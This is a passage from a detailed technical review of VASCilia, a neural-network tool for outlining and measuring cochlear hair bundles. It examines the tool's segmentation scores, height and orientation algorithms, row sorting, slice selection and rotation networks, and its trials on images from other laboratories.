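The researchers also repeated the scoring with IoU cut-offs from 0.1 to 1. The number of correct masks stayed high until the cut-off passed about 0.8 for the typical stacks and 0.72 for the complex ones, after which false positives and missed bundles increased noticeably. So most masks were much better than the 0.5 cut-off required. Two masks of equal size share 89% of their volume at an IoU of 0.8 and 84% at 0.72.

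IoU does not show where the remaining disagreement lies, which matters when measuring a bundle's height. A few extra voxels along the side hardly change the height, but the same number at the tip or foot could change it noticeably. The foot is riskier because the cuticular plate lies directly beneath it. As evidence that the masks leave out the plate, the 2026 paper shows two bundles from a 21-day-old mouse in every slice and from several angles, but the researchers did not measure how often the masks include part of the plate.

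All ten test stacks came from mice of the same age and strain as the training stacks, so the scores apply to images of that kind. Only four of the test stacks were complex, so one unusual sample could have shifted the lower score considerably.

The scores also come from an earlier version of the network than the one users downloaded. For the public release, the researchers retrained it on a wider set of images that included all 45 of these stacks. The extra images probably improved the network, but the ten test stacks were now part of its training data, so they could no longer be used to test the released version independently.

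### Comparison with two annotators

A score of 0.75 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two people would agree. Kassim and colleagues therefore compared the outlines that two annotators had drawn for the same stack, which contained 47 bundles. The average IoU between the two people was 0.70, almost the same as in the example of two 100-voxel masks that share 82 voxels. The network's masks agreed better with each annotator than the annotators did with each other, with averages of 0.76 and 0.74. (The main text gives the higher figure to the first annotator and a figure caption gives it to the second. The ten bundles shown in that figure fit the caption.)

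If two people reach only 0.70 on average, many human outlines would also fail a strict cut-off of 0.8. At that cut-off, a network's score depends partly on whose outlines the researchers use as the standard.

The researchers speculate that the network did better because it had learned from all five annotators and averaged their styles. This is plausible, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose one annotator marks a bundle from 0 to 10 on a ruler and another marks it from 2 to 12. Their marks share 8 units out of 12, an IoU of 0.67. A compromise from 1 to 11 shares 9 units out of 11 with each annotator's mark, a higher IoU of 0.82.

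But the compromise is not necessarily closer to the real bundle. If the bundle runs from 0 to 10, the first annotator was exactly right and the compromise is worse. Averaging removes differences between annotators but keeps the errors they share. If all five students tended to draw too far into the cuticular plate, the network would have learned to do the same and would still agree closely with them. The comparison therefore supports the view that the network agrees with a human annotator about as well as another annotator would, but it cannot show that the network is more accurate than people.

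Another possible explanation, besides averaging, is that the network is more consistent than a person. It applies the same rule to every slice, whereas someone drawing hundreds of polygons by hand will draw some a little tighter than others. That inconsistency would lower the agreement between two people even if they had the same idea of where a bundle ends. Training a network on one annotator's outlines alone could help separate the two explanations. If it still agreed with other people better than they agreed with one another, averaging across annotators could not be the main reason.

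In the 2026 paper, the researchers added statistical tests, which showed that the network agreed with each annotator significantly more than the annotators agreed with each other. Its agreement with one annotator did not differ significantly from its agreement with the other. But the tests treat the 47 bundles as independent, although all of them came from one piece of tissue and the same two people drew them. The results make it unlikely that the network's advantage depended on a few lucky bundles in this stack, but they do not show whether it would appear in another stack or with another pair of annotators. A complex stack might give different figures. The researchers also do not state outright that this stack was one of the ten test stacks, though they present the comparison alongside the test results.

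Kassim and colleagues call the two annotators experts, but the preprint's list of contributions credits the outlines to undergraduate students. Two experienced hair cell biologists might agree more closely than 0.70, which could shrink or eliminate the network's lead over them.

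## From outlines to measurements

VASCilia turns each mask, which shows where a bundle is, into the numbers biologists usually want. It calculates up to 15 general measurements, including the mask's volume, surface area and centroid (the average position of its points), and it can add up the brightness of the stain inside. Four other functions, designed for hair cells, measure a bundle's height, measure its direction, assign it to a row, and predict which region of the cochlea the stack came from. All four date from the June 2024 version, and by January 2026 the group had published most of the tests of how well they work.

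### Finding the tip and the base

VASCilia measures a bundle by picking two points from its mask and calculating the distance between them. A person measuring by hand follows the tallest stereocilium from foot to tip, but VASCilia can't do this because the mask covers the whole bundle without separating the stereocilia.

The program first flattens the mask into a silhouette. By this stage the rows run horizontally and the tips point towards the top of the picture, so it takes the silhouette's highest point as the tip. To find the base, it starts at the silhouette's centroid and moves straight down until it reaches the edge. Starting from the centroid matters for outer hair cells, whose V appears upside down in these images, because the silhouette's lowest point would be the end of an arm. If the arms are long and thin, the centroid can fall in the gap between them, and the published steps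 do not cover that case.

The program also assigns each point a depth. For the tip, it looks for the slices in which the mask contains that point. For the base, it uses the deepest slice that contains any part of the mask. The height is the straight-line distance between the two points in three dimensions, calculated with the same formula as in the manual method. An illustration in *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)* gives the distance between slices as 0.1099 micrometres (µm), which confirms that "nanometres" in the 2026 paper is a misprint.

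Suppose the tip lies 60 pixels directly above the base in the picture and 10 slices away in depth. With pixels of 0.043 µm and slices 0.11 µm apart, the two distances are 2.58 and 1.10 µm, so the height is √(2.58² + 1.10²), or 2.80 µm. Ignoring depth would give 2.58 µm, which is 8% too short.

In Kassim and colleagues' example from a 5-day-old mouse, rotated bundles spanned twice as many slices as straight ones but had similar heights. Three rotated bundles measured 1.65 to 1.75 µm, and a straight one measured 1.71 µm. The ten slices of a rotated bundle cover about 0.99 µm from first to last, so a rotated bundle 1.69 µm tall could have appeared as short as 1.37 µm in a flat view.

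The researchers therefore describe their measure as rotation-invariant. The distance formula is, but turning the bundle can change which two points the program chooses, because one of them is the highest point in the picture. A bundle that points straight at the viewer appears as a small patch, and the top edge of that patch may not be the tip of a stereocilium. Even in an ordinary view, the line between the points may not follow the tallest stereocilium, as the researchers acknowledged in their 2024 preprint.

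### A changed rule for depth

In June 2024, the program took the depth of the base from the *first* slice that contained any part of the mask, but in the 2026 paper it uses the deepest such slice. Whether these are different slices depends on which way the slices are numbered. The 2026 paper attributes the dimness of late slices partly to the laser penetrating less well, which suggests that the numbers run from the top of the tissue downwards.

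In that case, the first slice is at the tip end of the bundle, and the old rule, taken literally, put the base at the wrong depth. If the tip in the example above were in the first slice, the difference in depth would be zero and the height would be 2.58 µm. If the slices were numbered in the opposite direction, the two rules would be equivalent and only the wording would have improved.

The new rule takes the depth of the base from the whole mask, so a few stray voxels that extend into the cuticular plate can shift that depth. Two extra slices would raise the height in the example from 2.80 to 2.90 µm. The error would be larger for a bundle that stood more upright in the stack, because more of its height would lie in the depth direction.

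UCSD Manor Lab's *Calculating and Saving length for Bundle Heights*, a page of the online manual, gives a third description. It defines the tip as the highest point along the depth axis and the base as "the centroid or bottom-most point". According to the page, the program also erodes the mask, removing its outermost layer of points. This would slightly reduce the measured heights if the program chose the two points afterwards. These descriptions can't all be exact, so a laboratory that needs to know how its heights were measured should record the software version and check the code.

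When a user drags either point to a better position, the program recalculates the distance on screen, but the results file keeps the old value until the user saves again.

### The check on 18 bundles

To test VASCilia's height measurements, Kassim's group compared them with measurements that two observers had made independently in Fiji. The comparison used 18 bundles from four stacks, two from normal mice and two from *Eps8* knockout mice that had received gene therapy. Without the *Eps8* gene, stereocilia stay abnormally short. According to the preprint, Samprita Das and Alma Renero, both members of the group, made the manual height measurements.

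The published table lists all three measurements of every bundle, so readers can calculate statistics beyond those published. In the table below, the correlations and p-values come from Kassim and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from the individual measurements.

| Comparison | Correlation | Mean difference (µm) | 95% limits (µm) | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
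| VASCilia minus observer 1 | 0.942 | +0.11 | −0.38 to +0.60 | 0.078 |
| VASCilia minus observer 2 | 0.802 | +0.13 | −0.76 to +1.01 | 0.249 |
| Observer 1 minus observer 2 | 0.830 | +0.02 | −0.75 to +0.79 | 0.860 |

Correlation measures whether bundles that are tall by one method are also tall by the other, but not whether the two methods give the same heights. If VASCilia added exactly 1 µm to every height, its correlation with the observers' measurements would not change. Correlation also tends to be high when the bundles vary a lot in height, as these did, from about 1.7 to 4.5 µm.

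The researchers also used a paired t-test, and they count the lack of a significant difference as evidence that VASCilia performs comparably to experts. But this test asks only whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. Its result depends on the ratio

t = mean difference / (SD / √n)

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their scatter, and n is the number of bundles. More scatter makes t smaller, so a tool with wildly inconsistent errors can pass more easily than one with small, steady errors.

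VASCilia differed from observer 2 by slightly more on average than from observer 1, and the scatter of the differences was nearly twice as large (0.45 against 0.25 µm). Yet the p-value was higher for observer 2, which would mean better agreement by the researchers' interpretation. The comparison between the two observers had the highest p-value, 0.860, although they differed by as much as 0.68 µm on a single bundle. Their differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

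The 95% limits show how far apart two measurements of the same bundle are likely to be. They are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them if the differences follow a bell curve. For VASCilia and observer 1, the limits are 0.11 ± 0.49 µm, or roughly −0.4 to +0.6 µm. The bundles were about 3 µm tall on average, so two measurements of one bundle could easily differ by 10% or more. With only 18 bundles, each limit is uncertain by about 0.2 µm.

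The researchers' conclusion still holds up reasonably well on this better measure. VASCilia agreed with observer 1 more closely than the two observers agreed with each other. It agreed with observer 2 a little less closely than observer 1 did, but observer 2 seems to have been the less consistent observer. One bundle in the fourth stack shows how hard the task can be. VASCilia measured it at 3.00 µm, observer 1 at 2.56 µm and observer 2 at 1.97 µm.

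Kassim and colleagues say they sometimes moved the points by hand when a bundle lacked a typical V shape, but not whether they did so for any of these 18. If they did, the comparison tests the program together with its user. That is a fair test of how laboratories will probably use it on a few bundles, but less so for thousands of bundles that nobody inspects.

### Errors shared by a whole stack

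VASCilia's errors varied between the four stacks. It gave higher values than observer 1 for all eight bundles in the first two stacks, though one differed by only 0.007 µm, and lower values for five of the six bundles in the third. The average differences for the four stacks, in order, were +0.25, +0.28, −0.15 and +0.18 µm. Observer 1's habits alone don't explain this pattern, because the signs are the same when VASCilia is compared with the average of the two observers.

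Differences between stacks account for about 60% of the variation in these errors. If a bundle's stack made no difference, the expected share would be about 18%. Four stacks are too few to estimate this effect precisely, but it is large enough to take seriously.

An error shared by all the bundles in a stack can look like a difference between genotypes, because each stack comes from one animal and normal and mutant bundles are therefore always in different stacks. Suppose two animals have bundles of exactly the same height, but the program overestimates heights in one stack by 0.28 µm and underestimates them in the other by 0.15 µm. The results would show a difference of 0.43 µm between the genotypes. Averaging more bundles reduces random error, but this false difference would stay the same size with 50 bundles per stack as with four, and it would look more statistically significant.

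Researchers can address this by imaging several animals of each genotype and treating the animal, rather than the bundle, as the unit of comparison. They could also measure a few bundles in every stack by hand to check whether the program's measurements are consistently too large or too small. An error of this size would not hide a large difference, such as a mutation that halves the height of the bundles, but it might hide a difference of a few tenths of a micrometre.

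The 2024 preprint reports the same test on the same 18 bundles, with identical observer measurements but different values from VASCilia. Ten of the heights later rose and eight fell, by 0.02 to 0.40 µm, but the average barely changed. The correlation with observer 2 rose from 0.721 to 0.802, and the correlation with observer 1 rose only from 0.939 to 0.942. The higher correlations were already in the September 2025 revision of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*.

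In the 2024 values, however, the errors against observer 1 do not tend to run high in some stacks and low in others. Differences between stacks account for only about 15% of the variation in these errors, no more than chance would produce. The tendency therefore appeared with the revised measurements. The new depth rule could be responsible. If the masks in one stack tend to run too deep, perhaps because the staining is stronger, the measured base of every bundle in that stack moves down. But the masks or the manual corrections may also have changed between versions, and these causes cannot be separated using the published numbers.

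### Heights in mutant bundles

Kassim's group later ran two checks on mutant mice, each with 15 bundles. One used bundles from *Eps8* knockout mice, taken from six stacks, two from each region of the cochlea. The other used bundles from mice without working cadherin-23, a tip-link protein. The researchers deliberately chose badly disrupted bundles for this check, which was sensible because the rules for finding the tip and the base assume a fairly regular shape.

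VASCilia's average heights were close to the manual averages in both groups. For the *Eps8* bundles, the p-value was 0.609 with the t-test and 0.720 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and so is less affected by extreme values. For the cadherin-23 mutants, the p-values were 0.851 and 0.639.

These tests have the same limitation as the earlier ones, but they make a large average error unlikely. If the individual errors were as scattered as those against observer 1, an average error above about 0.14 µm would have been statistically significant. In very short bundles, even an error that small could be a noticeable share of the height. The p-values also don't measure the program's error on any particular disrupted bundle.

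### Which way a bundle points

VASCilia also works out direction from the flattened mask. The simpler of its two methods, "Height only", finds the lowest point on each side of the centroid. In a normal outer hair cell, these points are the ends of the V's two arms. The program draws a line between them and calculates its angle from the horizontal and vertical distances. If the right end is 40 pixels across and 4 pixels up from the left end, the line slopes by about 6°.

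A level line has an angle of 0°, but the group's published averages are close to 90°. The program must therefore add 90° or measure from the vertical to match the usual convention. The published description omits this step.

Bundles near the apex often lack a clear V, so the lowest point on one side may not be the end of an arm. The second method, "Height and Distance", looks for a point that is both low and far from the bundle's peak. UCSD Manor Lab's *Orientation Computation* recommends the simpler method for the base and middle of the cochlea and the second for the apex. Unlike PCP Auto Count, the earlier Fiji add-on, neither method needs a visible hole in the cuticular plate.

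The researchers compared VASCilia's angles with manual ones from Fiji in two sets of images, one of clear V shapes and one of irregular apical bundles:

| Images | Fiji mean | VASCilia mean | Fiji SD | VASCilia SD | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear V shapes | 94.04° | 93.36° | 8.83° | 8.44° | 0.083 |
| Irregular apical bundles | 87.94° | 86.88° | 7.80° | 5.90° | 0.274 |

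The average angles from VASCilia and manual measurement differ by about 1° or less, which is too little to matter in most experiments. The spread deserves more attention, because a polarity defect often makes bundles point in more varied directions without changing the average. In the apical images, VASCilia's angles were about a quarter less spread out than the manual ones. The person using Fiji may have measured these awkward shapes inconsistently, which would add spread, or VASCilia may have smoothed over real differences. Repeated manual measurements of the same bundles would help show which explanation is right. Until then, researchers should be cautious about comparing a spread from VASCilia with one measured by hand.

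A further test used young mice whose bundles do not align properly because of a mutation in *Pcdh15*, the gene for the other tip-link protein. The images came from an independent dataset made with a different microscope. Again the averages were similar, with p-values of 0.783 for the t-test and 0.965 for the Wilcoxon test. This is encouraging because the tissue had the kind of defect that researchers want to measure.

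Completely reversed bundles, in which the arms of the V point up the picture, are a different problem. The lowest points on either side of the centroid both lie close to the tip of the V, so a line between them is still roughly level. If "Height only" works as described, it would give a normal angle for a bundle rotated by 180°. This would be a serious error in mice without GPR156, for example, whose bundles in the first two outer rows stay reversed. Users should notice the error if they look at the lines drawn over the image, but not if they read only the results file.

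### Sorting bundles into rows

Inner and outer hair cells do different jobs, and damage or mutations can affect them differently, so researchers usually report heights separately for each row. VASCilia offers three ways to assign cells to rows.

The first two methods use only the positions of the bundles. K-means starts with four provisional centres, assigns each bundle to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its bundles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model fits four overlapping bell curves to the bundles' vertical positions and calculates how likely each bundle is to belong to each curve. The curves can have different widths, so the model can in principle handle rows that are more scattered than others. The program needs the saved height measurements before it can sort the rows, according to UCSD Manor Lab's *Cell Clustering*.

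Both methods work well when the rows are straight and clearly separated, but near the apex the rows often curve and crowd together. If a row bends upwards at its ends, a bundle there can be at the same height in the picture as the middle of the next row, so its vertical position is no longer enough to tell which row it belongs to.

The third method uses the image itself. Kassim's group trained a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks an image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it to label every pixel. It takes a maximum projection of the stack and marks the areas that belong to the inner row and to each of the three outer rows. These areas do not need accurate outlines, because VASCilia already has the masks and uses the network only to assign each one to a row.

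The training images were the same ones the group had used for the masks, with the rows labelled by hand. The researchers added copies rotated by 10° and 20° in both directions. They also added copies with everything outside the bundles blacked out, to prepare the network for stains that leave the background dark.

They tested all three methods on apical stacks, where sorting is hardest. In 25 stacks that the network had not seen in training, with 1,102 cells, the results were:

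| Method | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 136 | 12.3% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 169 | 15.3% |
| U-Net | 11 | 1.0% |

The Gaussian mixture model did worse than k-means, a simpler and less flexible statistical method. In one stack with strongly curved rows, the mixture model made 28 errors, k-means made 16, and the U-Net made none.

The researchers also report the totals for all 41 of their apical stacks, including those used in training: 202, 257 and 12 errors among 1,824 cells. By subtraction, the U-Net made one error among the 722 cells in stacks it had trained on. Its error rate was about seven times higher on new stacks, so the 1.0% figure is more reliable. That is still an excellent result, and the gap between the methods is so large that the group's statistical test adds little.

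There is no comparable count for the base and middle of the cochlea, where Kassim and colleagues say the cells are typically well aligned. Users can correct a mistake by entering the bundle's number and choosing another row. But all three methods have only four groups, so none can correctly classify cells in an occasional fourth row of outer hair cells.

### Predicting the region

The last of the four functions predicts whether a stack came from the base, middle or apex of the cochlea. Researchers normally record this when they dissect the tissue, so the prediction is probably most useful for checking labels or sorting old images that have lost their labels.

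The region classifier uses ResNet50, which also forms the first part of the mask-drawing model. The researchers started with a version trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million everyday images, and replaced its final layer with a three-output layer. They kept some of the original layers fixed and trained the rest on 1,896 slices from 109 stacks, with roughly equal numbers of stacks from each region. During training, they randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the slices so that the network would not depend on their framing, orientation or colour.

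The network classifies one slice at a time. VASCilia takes 13 slices, starting from the middle of the stack, and gives the stack the most common label among them. Users can change the number of slices, according to UCSD Manor Lab's *Region Prediction*.

Voting can greatly improve accuracy. If each slice had an 80% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a majority vote of 13 slices would be right 99.3% of the time. But neighbouring slices look alike, so the network will tend to repeat the same mistake across them, and the benefit will be smaller. The group did not publish the single-slice accuracy needed to measure how much voting helped.

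The network correctly predicted the region for 28 of the 29 stacks kept out of training, or 97%. It mislabelled one middle stack as base. Kassim and colleagues suggest that the two regions overlap in appearance, which is plausible because the cochlea changes gradually and the boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. With so few stacks, the true accuracy on similar images could be anywhere from about 82% to almost 100%. The researchers separated the training and test data by stack but do not say whether stacks from the same animal could appear in both. If so, the test was somewhat easier than predicting the region in a new animal.

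To see which parts of an image the network was using, the researchers used Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). The last convolutional layer of a network produces coarse maps, each of which is bright where the layer responded to a particular pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each map would raise the score for the correct label, and uses these values as weights to combine the maps into one. The combined map is laid over the original image to show which areas contributed most to the answer.

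The brightest areas were mostly on the hair bundles. This is reassuring, because a network can sometimes get the right answer from something irrelevant, such as a difference in how one batch of samples was prepared. But it does not show which property of the bundles mattered. The network could be responding to their height, shape, spacing or brightness, all of which can vary along the cochlea.

That uncertainty limits when researchers can trust the prediction. Bundles change drastically in shape between birth and day 21, as *Dimensions of a Living Cochlear Hair Bundle* notes, so a pattern that identifies the apex at one age may not do so at another. Relying on the prediction is even riskier for mutants. If the network relies on height, it could label the apex of a mouse without *Cilk1* as middle, because the stereocilia there are unusually short. For mutant tissue, it is therefore safer to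 use the region recorded at dissection.

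## Automatic preparation and images from other laboratories, 2024 to 2025

The first version of VASCilia required the user to choose the useful slices of each stack and rotate the stack until the rows of hair cells ran horizontally. Neither task is difficult, but someone had to be at the computer for every stack. Version 1.1.0 added a neural network for each task. Version 1.3.0 added batch processing, which works through a list of stacks unattended.

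The copy of the changelog on Safety CLI, a site that checks Python packages for security flaws, gives no release dates. Version 1.3.0 was already out in 2025, so both releases fall between June 2024 and the end of 2025. The revision of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)* that the group posted on 23 September 2025 describes both new networks. The releases also brought smaller changes, such as the options added in version 1.3.0 to load a third colour channel and choose the channel in which the program measures brightness.

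### Choosing the useful slices

The first of the two networks, the Z-Focus Tracker, sorts the slices of a stack into three zones. The early slices, taken before the microscope's focus reaches the tissue, show no cells. The middle slices show the bundles clearly. The late slices are faint and noisy because the tissue scatters light and less of the laser gets through. The program keeps only the middle zone.

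Kassim and colleagues designed a small network, ZFT-Net, for this task. It works on copies of the slices shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. In a slice 1,500 pixels wide, a bundle 70 pixels long would shrink to about 12 pixels, too few for measuring but enough to tell whether the slice shows bundles.

ZFT-Net has five blocks. In each, a convolutional layer applies filters, batch normalization brings the results into a steady range, the ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and a pooling layer shrinks the result by summarising each small patch as one value. If each pooling layer halves the width and height, as is usual, five blocks reduce a 256 × 256 grid to 8 × 8. Two fully connected layers, in which every value can affect every output, then produce a score for each zone. During training, a dropout layer switches off randomly chosen values so that the network can't depend on just a few of them.

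The group started with 135 stacks from 5-day-old mice and kept ten for testing. People assigned every slice to one of three zones. By the paper's count, 3,355 slices came before the cells, 2,088 were clear and 1,111 were noisy. The researchers then added rotated copies until each zone had 6,710 slices, because a network trained mostly on empty slices can do well in training by favouring the empty label. Later they added 13 stacks from 21-day-old mice and 22 from the Liberman laboratory, bringing the total to 7,722 slices per zone. They say the additions help the network handle different species, ages and microscopes, but the added stacks they describe all came from mice.

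On the ten test stacks, ZFT-Net sorted the slices as follows:

| Network's answer | Truly before the cells | Truly clear | Truly noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cells | 237 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear | 6 | 72 | 7 |
| Noisy | 0 | 3 | 159 |

The network put 468 of the 485 slices (96.5%) in the right zone. The published confusion matrix matches the reported precision and recall only if its columns are the true zones.

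Kassim and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 97.66%, because they calculated it differently. They scored each zone separately, measuring how often the network was right about whether a slice belonged to it, and averaged the three results (98.6%, 96.5% and 97.9%). Each misplaced slice therefore counts as two errors and one correct answer. If the network calls a noisy slice clear, for example, it is wrong about those two zones but right that the slice doesn't belong to the remaining one.

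The description of the training data may also contain an error. In the test stacks, 16% of the slices were clear and 34% were noisy, while the paper's counts for the full collection work out to 32% clear and 17% noisy. Swapping those two counts would make the proportions match closely. Either the counts are reversed in the paper or the test stacks had unusually few clear slices.

### How the Z-Focus Tracker compares

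The group tested four standard networks on the same slices. The table below recalculates the results from their published grids:

| Network | Slices in the right zone | Clear slices kept (of 76) | Other slices kept | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFT-Net | 468 (96.5%) | 72 | 13 | 0 |
| DenseNet121 | 455 (93.8%) | 69 | 22 | 3 |
| EfficientNet | 452 (93.2%) | 60 | 17 | 3 |
| ResNet10 | 447 (92.2%) | 72 | 34 | 6 |
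| ResNet18 | 444 (91.5%) | 65 | 29 | 9 |

A switch is a point where the network's predictions go out of order, for instance from clear to noisy and back to clear. A real stack passes through each zone only once, so a switch is always a mistake, and it makes unclear where the program should cut the stack.

ZFT-Net made no switches and never confused the first zone with the last, so all its errors must lie next to a boundary between zones. If each test stack contained all three zones, the network misplaced the first boundary by 0.7 slices on average and the second by 1.0. The slices are 0.11 µm apart, so these errors are about a tenth of a micrometre. Kassim and colleagues attribute two such errors in their example stack to the annotator's judgement, which is reasonable because the image fades gradually and nobody can identify the first bad slice exactly.

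Discarding a clear slice is the more serious mistake, because it can cut off part of a bundle. ZFT-Net did this four times. Three of these slices were at the deep end, where VASCilia locates the base of each bundle, and losing one slice there would make a bundle measure up to 0.11 µm shorter. Keeping an extra slice usually does less harm, because the mask network finds nothing to outline in an empty slice. But a late slice can contain the cuticular plate, which the mask network might then include.

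The researchers suggest that ZFT-Net performed best because deeper networks lose spatial detail when they start from such small images. This doesn't fit well with the other results, since DenseNet121, which has 121 layers, did better than ResNet10, which has ten. The group also chose ZFT-Net partly because of these results, so its lead might shrink a little on new stacks. A bigger limitation is that all ten test stacks came from 5-day-old mice. There is no separate score for adult tissue or for the Liberman laboratory's images.

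### Turning the stack the right way round

The second network, PCPAlignNet (Planar Cell Polarity Alignment Network), estimates how far a stack is rotated from the standard orientation so that the program can rotate it back.

The exact angle is hard to define, even for a person. After careful rotation by hand, one row may still slope slightly relative to another, and bundles within a row differ too. Kassim and colleagues therefore used 72 classes, from 0° to 355° in steps of 5°, rather than one for each degree.

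The stacks from 5-day-old and 21-day-old mice did not cover all 72 angles, so the researchers rotated every training slice to each angle. This gave 1,831 images per class, or 131,832 in total. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, and a network could learn to predict the angle from those corners instead of from the tissue. To prevent this, the researchers cropped each copy to the largest area without empty pixels. A square image rotated by 45° loses half its area this way, so its bundles look about 40% larger once the program resizes it. The researchers consider this variation in scale useful for training.

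They trained the network with cross-entropy, an error measure that depends only on the network's score for the correct class. It penalizes an answer that is off by 5° as much as one that is off by 180°, so training does not specifically discourage large errors.

To align a new stack, the program averages the network's scores for each of the 72 classes over all the slices. For example, if the 30° class scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three slices and the 210° class scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the averages are 0.67 and 0.33, so the program chooses 30° and rotates the stack by 360° − 30° = 330°. Unlike the simple vote in VASCilia's region classifier, averaging gives more weight to slices that the network classifies with high confidence.

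The group compared four networks and chose DenseNet121, which made no errors at all:

| Network | Mean error | Root mean square error | Largest error | Errors that would explain these figures in 19 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10.53° | 41.36° | 180° | one of 180°, four of 5° |
| ResNet18 | 10° | 41.33° | 180° | one of 180°, two of 5° |
| MobileNet | 10° | 41.33° | 180° | one of 180°, two of 5° |
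| DenseNet121 | 0° | 0° | 0° | none |

The last column is an inference. Kassim and colleagues describe the test set only as 10% of their stacks, but the error figures make it possible to estimate the number. With 19 stacks, one error of 180° and two of 5° give:

mean error = (180 + 5 + 5) / 19 = 10°

root mean square error = √((180² + 5² + 5²) / 19) = 41.33°

Both match the published figures for ResNet18 and MobileNet, and the same reasoning works for ResNet50. Thirty-eight stacks with twice as many errors would fit the figures equally well, but the group would have needed about 380 stacks in all, and it used only 148 of its own for the Z-Focus Tracker.

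If the estimate is right, each of the other three networks turned one stack upside down and was otherwise almost perfect, so DenseNet121's advantage was one stack and a few errors of 5°. A network that turned one stack in ten upside down would still make no such error in 19 stacks about one time in seven. The perfect score shows that PCPAlignNet usually works on the group's own images, but 19 stacks are too few to rule out occasional failures.

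Those failures would matter because VASCilia is designed for pictures with the inner row at the bottom, and it numbers the outer rows upwards from there. In an upside-down stack the third outer row is at the bottom, so the program could label it as the inner row. The simpler of its two methods for measuring direction would probably still return normal-looking angles, but anyone who looked at the picture would spot the problem at once.

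A zero error means only that the network assigned the stack to the same 5° class as the person did. The stack can still be tilted by up to 2.5°, which shifts the measured direction of every bundle in it by the same amount. A 2.5° shift is larger than the average differences between VASCilia's angles and manual ones, which are about 1°. It would hardly affect a study of reversed bundles, but it could matter in one looking for a shift of two or three degrees.

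### Running many stacks without a user

Automatic trimming and rotation made batch processing easy to add. The user lists the stacks in a spreadsheet file and presses a button. VASCilia processes them one after another and saves each stack's results in its own folder, so the user can open and check them later. A second button runs the whole sequence on the stack that is already open. UCSD Manor Lab's *Welcome to VASCilia's documentation!* still lists pages on manual trimming and rotation next to the automatic versions, so users can prepare a difficult stack themselves.

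The batch mode for several stacks also seems to link the outlines differently. The method in the paper links them by overlap alone, but according to the changelog on Safety CLI, the batch mode uses SORT, a tracking method designed for video. SORT predicts where each object will be in the next image and matches new detections to the predictions. According to an earlier package description, copied on the software-security site Socket, users had to download a separate program for this step because it was too large to include.

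The two methods should nearly always agree on well-separated bundles, since a bundle hardly moves between slices. They could disagree where bundles lean over each other or the signal drops out. Kassim and colleagues describe only the overlap method in their paper and give no separate mask scores for batch mode. A laboratory that plans to measure hundreds of stacks could first run a few with both methods and compare the masks.

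### The training set behind the released model

The group trained its released mask network on 77 stacks: 45 from 5-day-old mice, 10 from 21-day-old mice and 22 from the Liberman laboratory. Together they contained 901 slices and 29,963 outlines, or about 33 outlines per slice. Each bundle appears in several slices, so there are far fewer bundles than outlines.

The 45 stacks include the ten test stacks, so the published F1 scores are for an earlier model. Scoring the released model requires outlining new stacks by hand.

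Kassim and colleagues call the result a first attempt at a foundational model, meaning one that would work on other laboratories' images without further training. They ask other groups to contribute images, which would also be used for a planned atlas of the cochlea. The 77 stacks are a small start for such a model. All the mice seem to be from one laboratory strain, C57BL/6J, although the Liberman stacks add a different stain, microscope and way of preparing the tissue.

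Users download the trained networks separately from the program. Both the page for version 1.0.0 of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)* and the later guide, UCSD Manor Lab's *Installation*, list a mask network in a folder named "stereocilia_v7". Yet the earlier page lists only stacks from 5-day-old and 21-day-old mice as training data. Either that description was incomplete or the group replaced the network without renaming the folder. A laboratory that may need to repeat an analysis should therefore keep a copy of the network as well as record the version number.

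### Trials on other images

The group also tried VASCilia on mouse images from two other laboratories, which the paper calls Lab A and Lab B, and on human tissue. The conditions differed from its own in several ways:

| Images | Stain for the stereocilia | Microscope | Pixel width | Slice spacing | In the final training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassim's group | Phalloidin | Zeiss 880 Airyscan | 43 nm | 110 nm | Yes |
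| Lab A, mouse | Phalloidin | Leica SP8 or Olympus FV1000 | Varied | Not stated | No |
| Lab B, mouse | Antibody to espin | Leica SP8 | 38 nm | 250 nm | Yes, 22 stacks |
| Human | Antibody to espin | Leica SP8 | 38 nm | 217 nm | No |

Lab A provided the best test of whether the tool works on other laboratories' images. The images varied in mouse age, brightness, number of cells and image size. Lab A had also fixed its tissue for one hour instead of overnight and used a different dye. Kassim and colleagues report that the program outlined the bundles and completed every later step without fine-tuning. The 1.0.0 package page credits Artur Indzhykulian, a co-author of the paper, with providing images for testing, so Lab A is probably his laboratory. A test by people with no connection to the project would be stronger evidence.

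Lab B, the Liberman laboratory, exposed five-week-old mice to noise at 118 decibels for two hours and collected the tissue three weeks later. It stored the cochleae at −80 °C for two to three months before staining them with an antibody to espin, a protein in stereocilia, instead of phalloidin. This should reduce the background glow from actin. The wide spacing of Lab B's slices makes it harder to link a bundle from one slice to the next. A bundle 1 µm deep would appear in about nine of the VASCilia group's slices but only four of Lab B's.

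The final training set included 22 of Lab B's stacks, so success on that lab's images is weak evidence that the released model would work on images from laboratories outside its training data. The trial may have been a fairer test when the group first ran it, because the 1.0.0 page already links to a demonstration on Liberman images and describes training data that did not include any. The paper does not specify whether the Lab B stacks it shows were among the 22.

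The training set contained no human images, so the human trial tested the network on a new species. But according to the June 2024 version of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*, the human tissue went through a similar freezing step to Lab B's mouse tissue, and was labelled with the same espin antibody at the same dilution and imaged on the same model of microscope. The trial therefore suggests that human bundles look enough like mouse bundles for the network to recognise them, at least under conditions close to those of some of its training images.

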